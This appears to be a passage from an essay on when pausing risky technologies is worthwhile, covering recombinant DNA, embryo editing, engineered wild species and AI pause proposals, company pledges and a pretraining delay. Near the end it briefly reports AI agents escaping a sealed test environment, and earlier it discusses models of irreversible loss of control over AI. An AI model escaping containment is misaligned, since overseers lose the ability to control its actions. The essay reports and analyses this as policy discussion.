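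Acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses in climate policy too, and here the cautious choice is to act. Some people want to postpone limits on emissions because the science is improving and countries cannot recover money spent on unnecessary controls. But the OECD points out that warming and the damage it causes increase in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents a stylised model in which it is better to act early when people learn slowly and the climate could change quickly.

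### Rivals who do not wait

A pause prevents harm only if nobody else causes the same harm in the meantime. Suppose the additive would poison groundwater that two countries share, and either country's use would do the full $150 million of damage to the first. If the neighbour is certain to use it during the year, the first country's pause is worth only $18 million, less than using the additive now. If the chance is even, the pause is worth $40.5 million. The first country should stop waiting only if the neighbour is more than about 84 per cent likely to go ahead, so the mere possibility that someone else will use the additive is a poor argument against waiting.

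A company may lose customers to a faster rival but does not pay for most of the damage, so it can have good reason to rush even when the country would gain from a pause. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that early adopters give useful information to everyone else, so there can also be too much delay when each person waits for another to go first.

Rivals also limit how long a pause can last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for AI using estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, there is a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI in the 18 months after it can fully automate software engineering, if development continues at full speed. The example also assumes a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading company stopped. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause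 at the start of this period reduces the chance of losing control to 15 per cent if the company switches the computing power it was using to develop stronger models to safety research. A pause that produces no safety knowledge only adds risk, because the existing systems keep running.

With safety research at its usual level, an extra month of waiting stops being worthwhile shortly before month 16, because by then the current system is dangerous to keep running and there is less future danger for new research to prevent. These results depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, so the 15 per cent is an illustration of how a pause could work, not a forecast. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below the model's limit without delaying development by more than a year.

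### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes any pause hard to time. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee most of its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A town in 1900 could easily have kept cars out, but few residents would have predicted the suburbs and motorways. By the time their grandchildren could see the problem, many of them lived miles from work and depended on cars to get there.

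An early pause will not reveal effects that come only from widespread use. Fisher and Hanemann accept that quasi-option value gives a weaker case for delay when people have to develop something to learn about it. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether the seabed holds enough oil. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought that environmental decisions were more often like the second example.

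New technologies that change how people behave are often more like the oil wells. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) points out that laboratory tests can show a product's direct effects but may miss how people adjust to it. For example, AI that writes essays might discourage students by making assessment harder, but it might also eventually give them new ways to learn.

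Gans shows that when people can learn only through use, and can stop if things go badly, even a pessimist may have reason to start. Suppose a teaching program does either $100,000 of good or $150,000 of net harm in each year of use, with equal probability. One year's use loses $25,000 on average. But if that year reveals whether the program is harmful, the school can drop a harmful program and keep a good one. The expected gain in the second year is then $50,000, so the trial is worth $25,000 overall, ignoring the small discount for the later gain.

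Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption because they assume that people learn about a technology's risks over time, however widely they use it, and that some uses may be impossible to reverse. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be hard to remove even if they turned out to harm learning. Much of the disagreement with Gans is about facts, so anyone deciding whether a school should wait has to ask what teachers could learn without using the chatbot and whether they could really stop using it.

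### Staged trials

Collingridge proposed introducing technologies in small, flexible steps, so that people could learn quickly and correct mistakes easily. A staged trial does this by starting with limited use and expanding only if the measured results are good enough. Drug companies usually begin by testing a drug on a few dozen volunteers to look for dangerous side effects. They then give it to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose and see whether it seems to work. Finally, they compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in a much larger group. Doctors continue to report problems after the drug goes on sale.

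Limited use can be a good compromise, as with the soil additive. Suppose scientists can learn whether it poisons soil only by watching farmers use it. The government lets farmers treat one-twentieth of the fields for a year, which is enough to find out. If the additive is bad, the loss is $7.5 million instead of $150 million. If it is good, the treated fields lose nothing to the delay, and the total benefit is $90.5 million. The expected value is about $61 million, almost as much as waiting for a perfect laboratory test and far more than using the additive everywhere at once.

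A trial has to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a medicine seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of including no one the medicine harms. With 30,000 patients, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. A trial can also end too soon to reveal a disease that takes ten years to develop. But bigger and longer trials cost more and expose more people to harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a venture investor's model of firms adopting AI, makes the related point that a pilot is better than simply waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

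Staging also depends on being able to contain the harm. Farmers can fence off a treated field, but researchers can't limit a trial to one-twentieth of a country if they are testing a mosquito engineered to spread its genes through the wild population. The first release of such a mosquito may be irreversible, so researchers need to learn as much as they can in sealed laboratories beforehand.

Regulators can apply the same idea to a whole industry. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose that regulators cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that, in their model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much risk it is willing to take. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that keeping a new technology out of the sectors where it could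 do the most damage may also help, until the risk looks low enough. For example, a city could let driverless vehicles deliver parcels before they carry schoolchildren.

Somebody still has to decide when to move to the next stage. By then, the company has customers who like the product and investors who expect growth, so a regulator may find it harder to stop the trial than to approve it. Regulators can reduce this pressure by announcing before the trial which results would lead them to end it, and by requiring the company to set aside enough money to withdraw the product.

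## Pauses that have been tried

Regulators have rarely planned a pause that carefully. Most calls for a pause have come from people with no legal power to impose one, and many of them did not say what evidence would end it. We can compare pauses by who called for them, what authority those people had, what they hoped to learn, what ended each pause and what it achieved.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he held off. In July 1974 he and ten other American scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would make bacteria resistant to new antibiotics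 or able to produce toxins, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses.

The signers wrote for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government but cannot regulate anyone. Even so, biologists appear to have complied. Few laboratories could do the work, a handful of public agencies paid for most of it, and the people asking for the pause were giving up their own experiments.

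The pause lasted about eight months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their advice.

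Biologists learned little about the danger during the pause, because they had stopped the experiments that might have revealed it. They used the time to design precautions, which then let them gather evidence safely. In 1979, researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines as such results came in, and in 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. The pause had some value in keeping options open until more was known, but biologists learned most of what they needed by returning to work in stages.

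Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and scientists alone had lifted it. The people at Asilomar wanted to get back to their laboratories, and the organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. That left the question of how to stop microbes from escaping, which the participants were best able to answer. The authority claim does not resolve Kennedy's complaint, because everyone at Asilomar was human and the claim does not specify which humans should make the rules.

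The NIH guidelines also applied only to institutions that took NIH money. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. It asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off for three months while a board of residents heard from scientists on both sides, and later extended the pause. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council made those safeguards law in 1977. The residents reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, so the process may have added little safety, but it gave the people who would live near the laboratory a say in the risk.

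### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had called any such attempt irresponsible, but they had no way to prevent one.

The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, asked governments to block heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and found broad agreement among its people. The group wanted voluntary national pledges instead of a treaty.

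Governments never made that joint pledge, but many already had laws with the same effect. In 2020 Françoise Baylis, one of the 18, and her colleagues published a survey of 96 countries with relevant policies. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

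Since 2015 the United States Congress has used the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget to stop the agency from considering any trial that involves an edited embryo. The ban lapses unless Congress renews it each year, and in 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it before the full committee restored it. The annual vote gives people a regular chance to reconsider. But while the ban lasts, the agency can't review even the strongest laboratory evidence, so Congress has to decide whether to renew the ban without the agency's opinion.

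In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Most of their members work on treatments that change only the patient's own cells, so waiting would do little harm to their work, while a scandal over edited babies could damage it badly. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease might benefit from editing, but most of them can already have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so the case for waiting is fairly strong.

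In 2026 the matter depends on national laws, as it did before either call. Investors may not wait until 2035. In October 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Engineered wild species

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), best known for its Red List of threatened species, came close to calling for a pause. Under Motion 133, the IUCN would have asked its members not to consider releasing genetically engineered wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature. Its members include 92 states, more than 110 government agencies and over 1,200 non-governmental organisations, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025).

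The IUCN motion *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* gives irreversibility as one of its main reasons and cites the Rio Declaration. It would have let research continue in sealed laboratories. Unlike most such proposals, it also named who could end the pause, which would have lasted until IUCN's World Conservation Congress voted to lift it. But the Congress meets only every four years, and the motion did not specify what evidence should persuade it.

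The Wildlife Conservation Society argued that the moratorium would block promising tools, such as alternatives to the horseshoe crab blood that drug companies use to test medicines. This seems a poor example under the wording that reached the floor, because a factory can make the substitute without releasing any engineered organism. A mosquito engineered to wipe out the malaria-carrying members of its own species would be a better example, because it works only if people release it.

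IUCN members approved five amendments to the motion and then rejected it. The count is uncertain because IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as not approved but gives no figures. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, reports that it lost by one vote. *Innovation Wins* (2025), by Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic tools for conservation, also describes the result as narrow. IUCN counts the votes of government and non-government members separately, and a motion needs a majority in both counts, so this one may have lost by one vote in only one of them.

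The day before, members had adopted a policy under which they will judge uses of synthetic biology case by case. IUCN (2025) describes the policy as neither supporting nor opposing the technology. Revive & Restore reports that 88 per cent voted for it. If about half of the same voters also supported the moratorium, at least about 38 per cent voted for both. The two votes can be consistent, since someone can want each case judged carefully and still think that no release is ready yet.

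Even if the moratorium had passed, it would not have been binding. In 2004, IUCN called for a moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms, but farmers kept planting modified crops. A vote in favor might still have influenced the governments that negotiate biodiversity treaties, many of which are IUCN members.

### Two open letters about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories were supposed to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules that outside experts could check, and governments were supposed to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

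No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have done part of what the letter asked without meaning to. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has really paused or has only stopped work it was going to stop anyway.

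The letter probably did help make AI risk a political subject. Later that year the US government required companies to report their largest training runs, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. But many other people were pressing governments to act by then, and ChatGPT's popularity might have been enough on its own.

A few days after the letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator then listed the changes it required. OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age check, and the service returned after about four weeks. The order dealt with a much smaller problem than the letter did, but the regulator had legal power over the company and told it how to end the pause.

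In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again, this time asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as politicians, clergy and actors.

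This was in some ways a better proposal than the six-month pause, because the ban would end when there was scientific consensus and public support rather than after an arbitrary period. But the statement was only a sentence or two long and did not say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. People who want to wait could therefore cite any dissenting scientist as evidence that the conditions had not been met, while those who want to build could commission a favourable poll. No government has enacted the ban.

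*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. This is a more modest request than a pause, because it leaves open whether anyone should use the tools. The signers think that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once.

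### A company's promise to stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already made a unilateral promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

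On paper, Anthropic's commitment to pause was the best designed of the AI pauses, because the company had announced in advance what would start and end a pause. But Anthropic also judged whether its own models had reached the level that would trigger one, and it could rewrite the policy. On 24 February 2026 it removed the commitment. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies instead on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review.

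Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The argument has some force, since a pause is worth less if a rival goes ahead anyway, as with the soil additive. But Anthropic already had plenty of rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic said the difference was that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that the company had hoped for.

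thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, since a published policy at least lets people see when a company has changed its mind. But the public could not rely on the promise in exactly the situation it was for, when stopping would cost Anthropic its place in the race. The policy may have had its most lasting effect through legislation. GovAI credits company frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

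### The antitrust suit

If a company that stops alone only falls behind, an obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

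Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

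The plaintiffs object to the companies' attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to the complaint quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of the companies' fears but objects to who would be making the rules. He warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety.

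The court would have to decide whether an essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. Amodei wrote that the government should issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions, which suggests he did not think the companies were free to make a deal yet. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

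If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. A court could treat an agreement about safety tests more leniently than an agreement to release worse products, but the difference is not obvious when a product is dangerous because it is too capable.

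The suit puts companies that want to slow down in an awkward position whether or not it succeeds. Anthropic had said in February that stopping alone could make the world less safe, and by September a company could be sued for stopping with others. The remaining option was a government-mandated pause, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

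### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own initiative, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused training in September, for the second time, after its AI agents escaped from a sealed test environment, according to a Fortune headline.

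In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than pausing it. He describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait with each new model that advances the frontier.

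Lifland (2026) published estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project of how much time these measures would gain, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own calculations on the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
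|---|---|---|
| A six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A longer wait for every new model | With 60 to 90 days, about 2 months later and 3.5 to 5 months later | With 60 days, 126 days later |

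Six weeks shrinks to a few days because the company's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have and apply what they learn when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate. The statistician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

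These figures measure only delay, which was not the main purpose of the six weeks. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model much harder for a thief to copy, the pause could be quite valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would have. In Gan's model, too, a pause helps mainly through safety work. Outsiders need to know whether security and alignment have improved by January, and Amodei's announcement gave them no standard for judging that.

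They also have to trust that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose the chief executive's claim if it were false, because he had made it so publicly. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but much less than an inspector with access to the company's computers would.

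### Which pauses used public authority

One way to tell whether a pause uses public authority is to ask what could happen to someone who ignored it.

| Measure | Who was behind it | What could happen to someone who ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Scientists | Colleagues might disapprove, and funders might too |
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | A government agency | Their institution could lose federal money |
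| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | An elected city council | The city could fine them |
| Bans on edited embryos | National legislatures | In China and some other countries, they could go to prison |
| AI letter, 2023, and superintelligence statement, 2025 | Campaigners and researchers | Nothing |
| Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 | A regulator | The regulator could impose a large fine |
| IUCN motion, 2025 | States and private organisations | Nothing, even if it had passed |
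| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to 2026, and six-week delay | A company | Its managers could face criticism |

Only the NIH guidelines, the Cambridge ordinance, the embryo laws and the Italian order used public authority. The others were requests, or a company's decisions about its own work. The 1974 letter worked better than some laws do, even though it had no legal force. But its signers could stop much of the risky research by stopping their own, and they lost only a few months. The AI letter's signers were mostly asking somebody else to stop, at a possible cost of billions of dollars.

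Companies can act faster than legislatures and know more about their own systems, but they can also end a pause whenever they like. Whether a company delays a product that would have helped people or decides not to delay one, the people affected have no vote on the decision and usually no right to an explanation.

Governments can enforce a pause, but normally only within their own borders. Lifland thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The plan usefully specifies what would end the pause, but it depends on governments being willing to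 start one.

Governments can also use their authority to refuse a pause. Trump exercised public authority when he rejected the calls for regulation, as Cambridge did when it passed its ordinance, and American voters who disagree with him can punish his party. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving it that power, but he expects many of the decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle the disputes.
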